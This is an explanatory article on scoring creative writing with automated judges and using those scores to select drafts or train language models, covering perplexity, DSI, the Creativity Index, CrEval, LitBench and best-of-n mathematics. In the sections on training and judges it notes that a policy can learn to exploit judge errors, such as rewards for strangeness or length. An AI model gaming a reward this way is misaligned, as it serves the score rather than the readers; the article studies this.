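# Using an automated creativity judge to select or train language model outputs

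## What does it mean to use a creativity judge as a signal?

A creativity judge is a program that scores how creative a text is or picks the more creative of two texts. Most recent judges are language models. Developers use the verdicts either to choose among a writing model's drafts or to train the model to produce drafts that score better. In both cases, the judge replaces human readers, whose opinions the developers actually want but who cannot read every draft in a training run.

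### What the judge looks for

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2021), in their survey *Creativity and Machine Learning*, report more than a hundred definitions of creativity. They adopt philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's definition of it as the ability to produce ideas or artefacts that are "new, surprising and valuable". Huang and Rust (2024), in *Automating Creativity*, set a standard for each word. New means unlike existing works of the same kind. Surprising means contrary to what the evaluator expected, so it varies by evaluator. Valuable covers both quality relative to similar works and whether the intended audience likes the result. On their account, a work must meet every criterion, and high novelty does not make up for a lack of value.

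Suppose someone asks a language model for a one-sentence metaphor for forgetting. The model writes four drafts, and a judge scores them from 1 to 5. (The example is invented, scores included.)

| Draft | Judge's score |
|---|---|
| Forgetting is a fog that rolls in from the sea. | 2 |
| Forgetting is a thief in the night. | 2 |
| Forgetting is a librarian who moves every book one place to the left. | 5 |
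| Forgetting is a purple seventeen. | 3 |

The fog and the thief are easy to understand, but neither is new. The purple seventeen is new and surprising, but it is hard to see what it tells anyone about forgetting, so on a strict reading of Boden it should come last. The judge is partly measuring strangeness instead of creativity, and a model can learn to exploit that kind of error during training.

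A program can mark an arithmetic exercise by comparing it with the right answer. The librarian metaphor has no right answer, since plenty of other sentences would have worked as well. Comparing drafts with a metaphor by a good human writer would not help much, because the closest match would be a copy. *Automatic Poetry Generation with Mutual Reinforcement Learning* (Yi, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar problem with Chinese poems, where a model that had only learned to imitate its corpus kept using stock words, such as those for "don't know" and "no one".

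Human ratings of creativity are not a fully reliable standard either. In *Evaluating Text Creativity across Diverse Domains* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), three annotators rated 400 pairs of texts without any context and agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation rose to 0.75 when both texts in a pair answered the same prompt and the annotators could see it. A judge can therefore at most predict what a group of readers would say, and its accuracy has to be tested.

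### Turning verdicts into numbers

The model that writes the drafts is called the policy. Training adjusts it to raise a number called the reward, which here comes from the judge.

The scores in the table come from pointwise judging, in which the judge scores each text separately. In pairwise judging, the judge compares two texts for the same prompt and picks the more creative one. CrEval, the pairwise judge that Cao and colleagues trained, can also declare a tie. Pairwise judging fits the finding about shared prompts, but it requires more judgments. Four drafts need four pointwise scores or six pairwise comparisons. Running each pair in both orders is sensible because language models tend to favour a text for its position, but it doubles the comparisons to twelve. The developer must then turn the results into a ranking, which Cao and colleagues do by awarding three points for a win and one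 for a tie.

If a policy trains on one judge's scores and the same judge then measures an improvement, the result is weak evidence, because the training aimed to raise that judge's scores. Careful studies therefore separate the training judge, which supplies the reward, from a reference judge, which only grades the outcome. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), for instance, uses a separate learned model called "Gold" to grade policies trained on other judges' verdicts. (A reward model is a judge that has learned from preferences, and a generative one writes out its verdict as text.) The separation is useful because a judge's accuracy on a fixed test does not by itself predict how well it will work for training. Gold is still a model, though, and a high score from it is not the same as approval from human readers.

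### Three uses for the same scores

The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-n selection, which shows the user the highest-scoring draft, the one about the librarian, and discards the others. This doesn't change the policy, so it will keep writing about fog and thieves as often as before. It requires no training, but every request now involves generating four drafts and judging them.

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2024) built almost this system in *Creative Beam Search*. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 wrote candidates using a search method that penalises drafts for sharing words with one another. The same model then chose "the most creative answer" from the top four by voting four times, with the order rotated between votes. Thirty-one computer science students entered their own prompts and compared the selected draft with an ordinary sample from Llama 2. Over 217 comparisons,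 they found the selected draft more creative 45% of the time and the ordinary sample more creative 29% of the time. In the remaining 26%, they found the two too similar to tell apart.

Some of that gain could come from the search rather than the judge. In the 71% of comparisons where the judge picked a different draft from the one the search method ranked highest, the students preferred the judge's pick about twice as often as the ordinary draft. Where both picked the same draft, the students' preferences split evenly. This suggests the judge contributed something, although the sample is small and the researchers do not call the differences substantial.

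A developer who wants to improve the policy itself can turn the scores into preference pairs, with the librarian as the chosen answer and the thief as the rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then adjusts the policy's weights to make the chosen text likelier relative to the rejected text. The judging and training happen once, and afterwards each request needs only one draft. In its usual form, DPO ignores the size of the score gap. The librarian beat the thief by three points and the purple seventeen beat the thief by one, but DPO treats the two pairs the same. The pairs also come from a fixed set of drafts, so the judge never scores what the policy writes as it changes. Cao and colleagues used CrEval's rankings to decide which texts to reject in DPO, and had CrEval, GPT-4o and human annotators grade the trained policy.

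Reinforcement learning uses the judge throughout training. In one common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the training program compares each draft's score with the average of its group. The average here is 3, so the librarian is two points above it, the fog and the thief are each one point below, and the purple seventeen is at the average. Training makes the librarian more likely and the fog and the thief less likely, then the policy writes a new group of drafts and the cycle repeats. The judge must score every draft, so a run of 1,000 steps, with 64 prompts per step and four drafts per prompt, needs 256,000 scores.

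Because training compares each draft with the others in its group, it can reinforce nonsense when the other drafts score lower. If the policy had written a third cliché in place of the librarian, the scores would have been 2, 2, 2 and 3, and training would have reinforced the purple seventeen as the best draft in its group. The same mistake in best-of-n selection would spoil one answer but leave the model unchanged.

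### How far the policy moves

Both kinds of training pull the policy away from the model it started as, and researchers measure the distance with KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. To calculate it, they divide the probability that the trained policy writes a given text by the probability that the starting model writes it, take the logarithm, and average over many texts written by the trained policy. KL divergence is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the trained policy concentrates on texts that the starting model would rarely have written.

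Suppose, unrealistically, that the policy can only ever write the four metaphors above.

| Policy | Fog | Thief | Librarian | Seventeen | Average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% | 2.4 | 0 |
| Partly shifted | 20% | 20% | 50% | 10% | 3.6 | 0.53 |
| Librarian only | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 5.0 | 2.30 |

On the judge's score alone, the best policy writes about the librarian every single time. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, avoid that sort of outcome by maximising a different quantity:

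average reward ÷ *c* − KL divergence

where *c* is a constant that the developer picks. With *c* = 1 the partly shifted policy comes out at 3.07 and the librarian-only policy at 2.70, so some variety survives. With *c* = 0.5 the reward counts double, the figures become 6.67 and 7.70, and the librarian takes over. Much of the practical difficulty in this kind of training lies in setting that dial.

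Jaques and colleagues trained a melody-writing network with a reward based on music-theory rules. In the original network's melodies, 63% of notes fell in excessively repeated stretches, and training cut this to almost nothing. A version trained without a KL term tying it to the original network also followed the rules, but judged by the original network's probabilities, its choice of notes was close to random. The three versions with the KL term kept more of what the network had learned from real songs, and listeners recruited online found their melodies significantly more pleasing than the original network's. Of these three, listeners least liked the one that stayed closest to the original network. This tension also applies to a creativity reward, because the KL term preserves the original model's stock choices, such as the fog and the thief, along with its grammar.

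### Three targets under one name

Papers in this area use "creativity" for the creativity of a single text, for general writing quality, and for variety across many texts.

Cao and colleagues try to measure the creativity of a single text, which they explicitly distinguish from the creativity of the model that wrote it. But the data often measure a related quality, such as popularity. To test CrEval on unfamiliar stories, they took pairs from a collection of writing prompts and treated the story with at least eleven more likes as more creative. LitBench, a widely used test for creative-writing judges, uses human judgments derived from Reddit stories, and *EnGRICH* (2026) reports accuracy on it as agreement with those judgments. People upvote stories for being funny, moving or well paced, so a judge that predicts upvotes has learned what readers like. This overlaps with creativity, but it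 also leads the judge to reward conventional stories told well.

Variety is a property of a set of texts, so a score for a single text can't measure it. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) measures variety and novelty together using semantic entropy, which is high when a model's answers are spread across many different meanings. It separately measures whether an answer fulfils the task.

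Other work combines the targets into one score. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) includes a judge prompt for a classic creativity exercise, listing unusual uses for an everyday object. The judge gives a list of five uses a single score from 1 to 5, taking into account how original they are, how much they differ from one another, and whether they are physically possible. This is a reasonable way to score a single list, but it only covers variety within one answer, so a policy that always gave the same five clever uses for a brick could still get full marks.

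*Training Emergent Joint Associations* (2025) uses a language model's score for associative thinking as the reward and reports a correlation of 0.78 between that score and human creativity ratings on a sample of stories. This correlation is decent evidence that the score measures the creativity of individual stories, but it cannot show whether the stories resemble one another.

The metaphors show that improving one target can leave another unchanged or make it worse. Tightening the rhythm of the fog sentence improves the writing but adds no new idea. Making the policy write about the librarian every time raises the creativity score of each answer, but a user who asks ten times gets the same idea ten times. Sampling more randomly gives more variety, but also more nonsense like the purple seventeen.

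The poems of Yi and colleagues show that quality and variety can rise together, but that measuring one does not reveal the other. A rival system, built by other researchers with innovation in mind, had a ratio of distinct word pairs of 0.184, against 0.126 for a basic model, yet human raters scored its overall quality only slightly higher, at 2.68 against 2.58. The policy that Yi and colleagues trained exceeded the basic model on both measures. Its variety of phrasing was about the same as the rival's, at 0.181, but its overall rating was 3.60. Its reward covered fluency, coherence, meaningfulness and overall quality, but not creativity.

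### Early history

The approach is about ten years old. The 2017 survey *Music Generation by Deep Learning* credits RL-Tuner, an earlier system by Jaques and colleagues, with pioneering reinforcement learning for melodies. Its reward combined similarity to what a network had learned from existing music with obedience to rules that the user set. The 2018 work on Chinese quatrains replaced such rules with automatic scorers for the criteria that human critics use. One scorer was a classifier that distinguished between computer-written poems, ordinary human poems and masterpieces. In *Generate and Revise* (2021), reinforcement learning taught a model to revise its own drafts of poems. Franceschelli and Musolesi concluded in their survey that the rewards typically secured value, and that they could also target novelty and surprise but did not do so in current models. In 2024, Huang and Rust addressed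 that gap by proposing rewards for novelty, surprise and value. The weights depend on the goal, with more on value when adding features to an existing product and more on surprise when looking for business ideas. They demonstrated the idea without training a model. GPT-4 wrote a marketing strategy for Starbucks and then rated it on three-point scales in the roles of a marketing specialist, the brand manager and a customer. It gave the strategy the top mark in all three roles.

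## How does an automated judge score creativity, and how often do people agree with it?

Creativity judges come in three types. Formulas measure a property of the text, such as how unusual its wording is. Prompted language models are general-purpose models that a developer asks for a score or a choice. Trained evaluators have learned from examples of more and less creative writing.

Researchers usually test a judge on pairs of texts and count how often it picks the same winner as people did. Percentages from different tests are hard to compare, partly because a judge that guesses at random will be right half the time when one text must win, but only a third of the time when a tie is also a possible verdict. The human labels also differ from test to test, and some of them reflect general quality or popularity more than creativity.

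### Formulas

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The model reads one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × the sum of log *p* over all tokens)

where *p* is the probability of each token. If every token had a probability of one in eight, the perplexity would be 8. Using it as a creativity score means treating unpredictable text as creative. "Forgetting is a thief in the night" would score low, because a language model can see "night" coming. "Forgetting is a purple seventeen" would probably score highest of the four metaphors in the earlier example, since perplexity can't tell a surprising idea from a mistake.

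Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, tested perplexity and several other measures on three kinds of text. They compared 150 film plots by human writers with 150 by language models, unconventional solutions to practical problems with conventional ones, and accepted submissions to a machine-learning conference with rejected ones. They treated the human, unconventional and accepted texts as creative. Annotators who picked the more creative text in a sample of pairs agreed with these labels 73% of the time, so the labels are rough, but perplexity should still have differed between the groups and did not. Human plots averaged 7.0 and machine plots 7.4, with standard deviations of about 4, so if anything the plots labeled creative had slightly lower perplexity, when a measure of creativity should have scored them higher.

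Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found that short texts look unpredictable because the model has no context for the first few tokens. A story consisting of the word "Silence" had a perplexity of roughly 490 until they put the writing prompt in front of it. They also tried to produce pairs of equally good stories that differed only in predictability, but couldn't. Raising the randomness of the sampling gave less predictable stories, but some were incoherent, including one about a map whose river exists in one line and not in the next. The two researchers rated eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and picked the more predictable story as more creative in six. Eight pairs is very few, and they had chosen four of them to be extreme, but the result is the opposite of what we would expect if less predictable stories were more creative.

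Divergent semantic integration (DSI) measures how far apart the words of a text are in meaning. BERT, an older language model, turns each word into a vector that depends on its context, and the score is the average distance between those vectors:

DSI = the average of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs of words

A text that combines distant ideas, such as forgetting and librarians, gets a high score whether or not it connects them, and the formula doesn't take the prompt into account. Lu and colleagues tried a related score. They had a language model extract the five main concepts from a text, then averaged the distances between those concepts. Conventional and unconventional solutions both scored 0.402, and rejected papers scored slightly higher than accepted ones.

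*AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024) introduced the Creativity Index, which measures how little of a text one could rebuild from snippets already on the web. A search algorithm finds stretches of the text that appear online, word for word or nearly so. For a chosen length *L*, a word counts as unique if it isn't part of any matching stretch of *L* words or more. The index is the average share of unique words over several values of *L*.

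Suppose "a thief in the night" is the longest part of "Forgetting is a thief in the night" that appears on the web. At *L* = 5, the match covers five of the seven words, so the share of unique words is 0.29. At *L* = 6 and *L* = 7, nothing matches and the share is 1. The average is 0.76, which is high for a cliché. The "purple seventeen" example presumably matches nothing and scores 1.

The index separated the groups well on the film plots, scoring human writers 0.72 and language models 0.53. It scored them 0.76 and 0.75 on the practical problems, and could not separate them at all on the papers. Lu and colleagues conclude that it detects unusual phrasing, which matters in fiction, but not original ideas, which people can express in ordinary words. The scores also depend a good deal on the choice of *L*. With one collection of web text as the reference, the gap between human and machine plots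 was 0.22 at *L* = 5 but only 0.09 when averaged over lengths from 5 to 11.

A fourth measure counts common grammatical patterns. At least one such pattern appeared in 97% of the machine plots and 77% of the human ones. The machine plots repeatedly used the phrase "takes a turn when" to describe a change in somebody's life or journey. But the unconventional solutions used stock patterns more often than the conventional ones, so this is a measure of style as well.

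### Prompted language models

A language model judge can at least consider the prompt and the meaning of the text. The developer describes the criteria and often asks the model to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Lu and colleagues got their best results from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which rated plots from 1 to 5 for originality, logic and other qualities. Human plots averaged 2.69 and machine plots 2.02. Accepted and rejected papers scored almost the same, at 2.84 and 2.85.

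A plot counted as creative only if it scored at least 4 for both logic and originality. Under this cutoff, 3 of the 150 human plots passed and none of the machine plots did, so the judge was right only 51% of the time. Much of the failure comes from the cutoff. A harsh judge can still rank drafts correctly, which is all that selecting a draft requires.

The same judge was consistent in only 40% of cases when given the same text three times. When Lu and colleagues asked whether a solution was unconventional instead of whether it was conventional, about 20% of the verdicts contradicted the earlier ones.

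Recent models still agree only weakly with people when scoring creativity directly. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Analysis-Judging*, used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other recent models to score 200 responses to a creative problem-solving exercise. Each response identifies challenges in an imagined future, proposes solutions and develops one into a plan. The researchers compared the models' scores with human ones using weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and which penalises large errors more than small ones. Direct scoring averaged 0.24, while the reliability between two human scorers was 0.84. Agreement was reasonably good for fluency, which is mostly a count of usable ideas (0.56 and 0.71 in the two steps that measured it), but lower for originality (0.36 and 0.32).

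Asking the models to reason step by step before scoring did not help, but splitting the work between two models did. One wrote notes on the response under each criterion, and the other scored the notes without seeing the response. This raised average agreement to 0.64, compared with 0.47 for a model that Wang and colleagues trained on human scores. Their explanation is that direct scoring rewards long answers and errs towards leniency, and that a judge working from notes has less opportunity to do either. The average includes some criteria that aren't about creativity, such as whether the response states its evaluation criteria correctly, but agreement on originality also rose, to 0.67 and 0.70.

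People sometimes disagree about creativity, which makes it hard to decide whose verdicts an automated judge should match. *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used yes-or-no verdicts from three experts, who did not always agree, on the originality and flexibility of 48 stories. The researchers showed GPT-5 one example of an expert's verdict and asked it to predict other verdicts by the same expert. Its predictions correlated with the real verdicts at only 0.24. It leaned towards "no" and correctly predicted about a quarter of the expert's "yes" verdicts. A small model that they trained on the experts' verdicts and written explanations reached a correlation of 0.61. Some of what looks like error in a general-purpose judge may therefore be ordinary variation in taste, which no single verdict could match.

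### Training a judge: CrEval

Cao and colleagues found that human raters agree more when the two texts they compare answer the same prompt. They therefore trained CrEval, the pairwise judge they presented at ICLR 2026, on examples that each consist of one prompt and two responses.

The training data, CreataSet, start from about 113,000 texts in 87 domains, including jokes, poems, song lyrics and prose. Many of these had no instruction, so Cao and colleagues trained a model to write one that each text could have answered. Two language models, with 14 billion and 2 billion parameters, then wrote more responses to the same instructions. Each model wrote some with an ordinary prompt and some with a prompt that encouraged imagination.

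The researchers had over a million responses, too many for people to label, so they assumed that the stronger model's response was more creative than the weaker model's, and that a response to the imaginative prompt was more creative than one to the ordinary prompt. They counted two ordinary responses from the same model as a tie. When three annotators checked a sample, the assumption about stronger models held 86.6% of the time and the one about prompts 81.4%.

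The judge's scores are accurate enough to train on, but the errors may not be random. A 14-billion-parameter model also writes more fluently and follows instructions better than a 2-billion-parameter one. A judge that learns to prefer the larger model's output may therefore be learning, at least partly, to reward general quality rather than creativity.

To counter position bias, the researchers trained CrEval on each pair of texts in both orders, adjusting the label to match. After this training, its verdict stayed the same in 94.4% of cases when they swapped the texts. They also added responses to unrelated prompts and labelled them as the least creative, to teach the judge that a creative response must also answer the prompt.

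For the test set, 30 people from 18 academic fields rated responses on a four-point scale. A pair of responses counted as having a winner if their average ratings differed by more than 0.3 and as a tie if they differed by less than 0.1. The averages were very stable, with a reliability of 0.92, but averaging hides a lot of disagreement. If all 30 people rated every response, a reliability of 0.92 for the averages implies only about 0.28 for one person's ratings. So the test measures how well an automated judge predicts a group's average rating, which a single reader could easily disagree with.

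| Judge | Family | Agreement with people | Kappa (agreement beyond chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrEval-14B | Trained | 0.762 | 0.613 |
| CrEval-7B | Trained | 0.745 | 0.601 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted | 0.740 | 0.609 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (CrEval-14B before training) | Prompted | 0.661 | 0.523 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 0.642 | 0.519 |
| Creativity Index | Formula | 0.568 | 0.231 |
| DSI | Formula | 0.457 | 0.175 |
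| Perplexity | Formula | 0.430 | −0.042 |

Cao and colleagues say that CrEval outperforms GPT-4o by 18.7%, which is a relative figure (0.762 divided by 0.642). The absolute difference is 12 percentage points. CrEval leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet by only about two points, and by almost nothing on kappa. Both comparison models are now old. CrEval's improvement over the model it started from is more impressive, because training added ten points to a fairly small model that anyone can run cheaply. The gains were uneven, though, and on song lyrics CrEval-14B did slightly worse than the model it started from.

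The gain from training depended mostly on the original texts, many of them by human writers. Without them, agreement for the 7-billion-parameter version fell from 0.745 to 0.589, barely above the untrained model's 0.574. The judge may have learned what good human writing looks like, or it may merely have learned to tell human writing from machine writing. Because the test set also mixes original texts with responses from GPT-4o-mini, the ability to tell them apart could account for some of the agreement.

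The data are mostly in Simplified Chinese, and the researchers say that creativity depends heavily on language and culture. CrEval beat GPT-4o on three outside collections, including English stories, but one of the collections had only 36 pairs and treated the human story as the more creative one in every pair. How well CrEval judges English creativity therefore remains fairly uncertain.

### Learning from Reddit votes: LitBench

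*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) takes its labels from Reddit upvotes, which were given by readers who were not taking part in a study. The stories come from a forum where users post writing prompts and others respond with fiction. Each pair contains two people's responses to the same prompt, one of which received more upvotes. The dataset has 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 more recent pairs for testing.

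Raw vote counts would be a poor guide, so the researchers filtered the story pairs. Both stories needed at least ten upvotes, and their counts had to differ by at least 25%. The winner also had to be the later post, so that it could not have won by being visible for longer. Winning stories were still longer 65% of the time, so the researchers removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. This filtering helped more than extra data did. A small judge trained on over a million loosely filtered pairs levelled off at 70% accuracy and was strongly biased towards longer stories.

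The best judge trained on the filtered data reached 78%. It is a Bradley–Terry reward model, the standard kind in preference training. It gives each text a score *r*, and the difference between two scores sets the predicted chance that people prefer text A:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B)))

A text that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead raises the chance to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the actual winners as likely as possible. A generative reward model that answered only "A" or "B" did about equally well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best judge without special training, agreeing with people 73% of the time, and small untrained models agreed with people between 56% and 60% of the time.

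An upvote records that a reader liked a story enough to click, but not why, and the reader may never have opened the competing story. In an earlier version of the paper, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) note that people also upvote for social reasons, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. Three of the six prompts they tried for the untrained judges asked which story would get more upvotes, rather than asking directly about writing quality.

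The votes do partly reflect qualities of the writing. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that winners often had a twist, a clever punchline or surprising humour, while losers tended to be dry or confusing. They also trained a simple model on interpretable features, such as introspection, emotional resonance and shifts in tone, which predicted 61% of the outcomes. Reddit voters clearly reward surprise, among other things, although nobody asked them about creativity.

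The trained judge's skill carried over only weakly to machine writing. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the judge picked the best and worst for each prompt. Online raters preferred the story the judge had picked as best 56.4% of the time. This is a modest result, because the best and worst of 64 stories should be the easiest pair for a good judge to tell apart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance, according to the 2025 version. Perhaps the stories were too similar for raters to have a strong preference, or perhaps the signs of quality in amateur fiction don't apply to text that is already fluent.

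### When neither text has obvious faults

A judge can do well on many tests by spotting mistakes. Ying, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, tried to prevent this with WritingPreferenceBench, a test of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of machine-written texts. They discarded texts with serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or clear departures from the prompt, and pairs that differed greatly in length. Trained annotators then scored each text from 0 to 3, and a pair went into the test only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point.

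Standard reward models, which output a single number, averaged 52.7%, close to guessing. Ying and colleagues note that such models reach 95% on tests of safety, factual accuracy and instruction-following, and conclude that the models mainly learn to detect errors.

The direction of that result seems right, but its size is less certain. The 95% comes from a different set of texts, so nobody has shown that removing errors from the same pairs causes the drop. One of the four reward models was built for mathematics, so there is little reason to expect it to judge fiction well. Another, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 62.6% in English, well above chance on 1,200 pairs. Two of the models have identical English results in every genre, which looks like a copying error, but replacing one of their 46.8% averages with 60% would raise the overall figure only to 54.4%. The texts were also only loosely matched for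 length, since the winning English texts varied three times as much in length as the losing ones.

The labels measure overall quality as much as creativity. A score of 3 means creative and good enough to publish, 2 means competent but predictable, and 1 means formulaic. The genres range from poetry to product manuals and meeting minutes. The prompted judges had slightly different instructions, which were to choose on creativity, style and emotional resonance. They averaged 53.9%. The best, Doubao-1.5-Pro, reached 68.7% in English, while OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1%.

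Accuracy varied widely by genre. In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the annotators on 80% of poetry pairs and 35% of script pairs. Small samples explain some of this variation. Nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests about eleven pairs, so one verdict would change a judge's score by about nine percentage points. There also seem to be only about 23 pairs of English scripts, but 13 of the 14 prompted judges scored below 50% on them. Random errors would spread the scores more evenly around 50%, so the judges probably shared a taste in scripts that the annotators did not. Training a model with such a judge would push it away from what the annotators preferred.

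The highest score in *Beyond Correctness*, 81.8% in English, went to a generative reward model that writes out its reasoning before deciding. Ying and colleagues infer that judging subjective quality may require such reasoning. But in LitBench, training a judge to write reasons first lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%. Other results in *Beyond Correctness* also don't show a general benefit. Another reasoning reward model of the same size scored 56.8%, and prompted models with extra reasoning did no better than those without it. The top model's success is probably due more to how its developers trained it than to reasoning itself.

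### Does training give judges a taste for the predictable?

Most prompted judges are chat models, which developers make by post-training a raw language model. Post-training includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model imitates example answers, and often DPO. Post-training makes a model's writing more predictable. If it also made the model prefer predictable writing, a judge would penalise the originality it is supposed to reward.

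Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this on two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Each of the seven copies wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts. Each copy then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Raw models can't follow instructions, so the researchers showed a judge two stories followed by the unfinished sentence "The more creative response is Response". They recorded the probabilities that it gave to "A" and "B", and averaged over both orders. They also ran a version with "better" in place of "creative". For each judge they then fitted the equation

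probability of choosing *x* = *a* + *b* × (surprise of *x* − surprise of *y*) + *c* × (difference in log length)

where surprise is the logarithm of perplexity. A negative *b* means that the judge prefers the more predictable story, and a *b* that became more negative with training would confirm the worry.

The stories became more predictable after post-training. As measured by a raw model from the other family, they were 7 to 9% less surprising per token for OLMo-2 and 24 to 25% less for Zephyr. The judging hardly changed, and when the judges were asked which story was better, no judge's estimated preference for the predictable story grew by even one percentage point. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten prompts, and growth of up to about five points remains possible for the pairs that differed most. Because every pair compared stories from different training stages,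 the study also can't establish whether the judges like or dislike predictability itself. It does make a large shift in their preferences unlikely for these two model families.

A different problem appeared in a test of whether the judges worked at all. Each judge compared intact stories with copies whose words had been shuffled, and passed if it preferred the intact story at least 80% of the time.

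| Judge | Chose the intact story as "more creative" | Chose the intact story as "better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, raw | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, after SFT | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo-2, after DPO | 47% | 98% |
| OLMo-2, final | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr, raw | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr, after SFT | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, after DPO | 40% | 98% |

Every post-trained judge failed when asked about creativity, although every judge passed when asked about quality. On the creativity question, most of them mainly answered "A" regardless of the order of the texts. Zephyr after SFT instead confidently chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that this judge equated "creative" with "unusual", regardless of whether the text was any good.

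Asking which text is better is therefore safer with small judges like these, but it gives little information about creativity in particular. Both wordings also have other weaknesses. When the question was about creativity, post-training strengthened the preference for longer stories in both families of judges, and the final models were more sensitive than the raw models to the order of the texts. When asked which story was better, the judges were only 50% to 70% accurate at detecting that one story answered a different prompt.

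Scrambled stories are an extreme test, and on real pairs the same judges gave varied answers that were sometimes sensible. Larger models may not have this problem, and not all small ones fail completely. Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter chat model, agreed with people on 57% of CrEval's test pairs when asked about creativity, compared with about 33% for guessing. Still, the scrambled-story test is easy to run, and a developer could try it on any judge before training a model to score well with it.

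## How does choosing the best of several drafts work, and how much does it help?

Best-of-n selection generates n drafts and shows the user only the one the judge rates highest. The improvement depends on the number of drafts, how much they differ in quality, and how accurately the judge's ratings reflect those differences.

### Scores and tournaments

With a pointwise judge, the program keeps the draft with the highest score, choosing at random if several tie. Scoring n drafts takes n calls to the judge.

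A pairwise judge compares two drafts at a time, so choosing the best of n drafts requires a tournament. In a round robin, the judge compares every draft with every other, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. In a knockout, the program pairs up the drafts, discards the losers and repeats until one draft remains. Each comparison eliminates one draft, so a knockout takes n − 1 comparisons.

| Drafts | Pointwise scores | Knockout comparisons | Round-robin comparisons |
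|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | 120 |
| 64 | 64 | 63 | 2,016 |

A knockout needs few comparisons, but one mistake by the judge can eliminate the best draft. If the judge picks the better draft 75% of the time, the best of eight drafts will win all three of its rounds only 42% of the time. In a round robin, the best draft could lose one comparison and still come first.

The rotated voting in Franceschelli and Musolesi's Creative Beam Search takes only four calls for four drafts. Every call has to include every draft, so the method suits short answers better than long stories.

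Scores can also produce too many ties. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 ordinary chat prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, and 67% of response pairs tied. On a separate set of pairs, direct comparison reduced ties from 60% to 4%. It also achieved 61% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have given, compared with 21% for scoring.

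However, scores did better than full round robins of comparisons when the judge chose among four responses. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 captured 80% of the possible improvement with scores and 69% with comparisons, which used about twice as many tokens. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller judge, also did better with scores. A developer probably has to test both methods on the actual task. Developers can also score each draft several times and average the results. In Landesberg's test, averaging five scores cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but it raised the accuracy of the choice only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

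### The expected gain

Suppose we measure both the judge's score *J* and the human score *H* in standard deviations from the average draft for the same prompt. If the two scores are jointly normal (they follow a two-dimensional bell curve) with correlation *r*, then

*H* = *r* × *J* + noise

where the noise averages zero and is independent of *J*. Selection picks the draft with the highest *J*. Because this choice depends only on *J*, the noise in the winning draft still averages zero. The expected human score of the winner is therefore

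expected gain = *r* × (expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws)

The table shows this calculation for *r* = 0.5. The last column gives the approximate chance that people would score the selected draft above one new, unselected draft.

| Drafts | Expected maximum | Gain in standard deviations | Chance of beating an ordinary draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 65% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 74% |
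| 64 | 2.34 | 1.17 | 81% |

The first few drafts help the most. Going from 4 to 16 drafts adds 0.37 standard deviations, while going from 16 to 64 adds 0.29. With 16 drafts, improving the judge to *r* = 0.66 would give the same gain as quadrupling the number of drafts.

A perfect judge has *r* = 1, so *r* is also the share of the possible gain that an imperfect judge captures. Landesberg's results fit this closely. Five judges with correlations of 0.70, 0.47, 0.42, 0.27 and 0.23 with the reference scores captured 69%, 44%, 48%, 24% and 19% of the possible gain, respectively. The references were quality scores supplied with the dataset, and the prompts were general chat, so the results support the formula but provide little evidence about creativity.

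The correlation has to be measured among drafts for the same prompt. Across all 5,000 prompts, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but within a prompt the correlation was 0.27. The judge captured 21% of the possible gain. Some prompts lead to good responses from every model and others to poor ones. A judge whose scores reflect this difference will have a higher overall correlation, but it will be no better at choosing among four responses to one prompt.

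The gain is also measured in standard deviations, so it is small in absolute terms when the drafts are much alike. Most of Landesberg's candidates came from different models or different instructions. In a pilot where one model wrote all four drafts, GPT-4.1-mini captured only 2% of the possible gain. The pilot had just 24 prompts, so the exact figure is unreliable, but best-of-n selection normally chooses among drafts from a single policy, as the pilot did.

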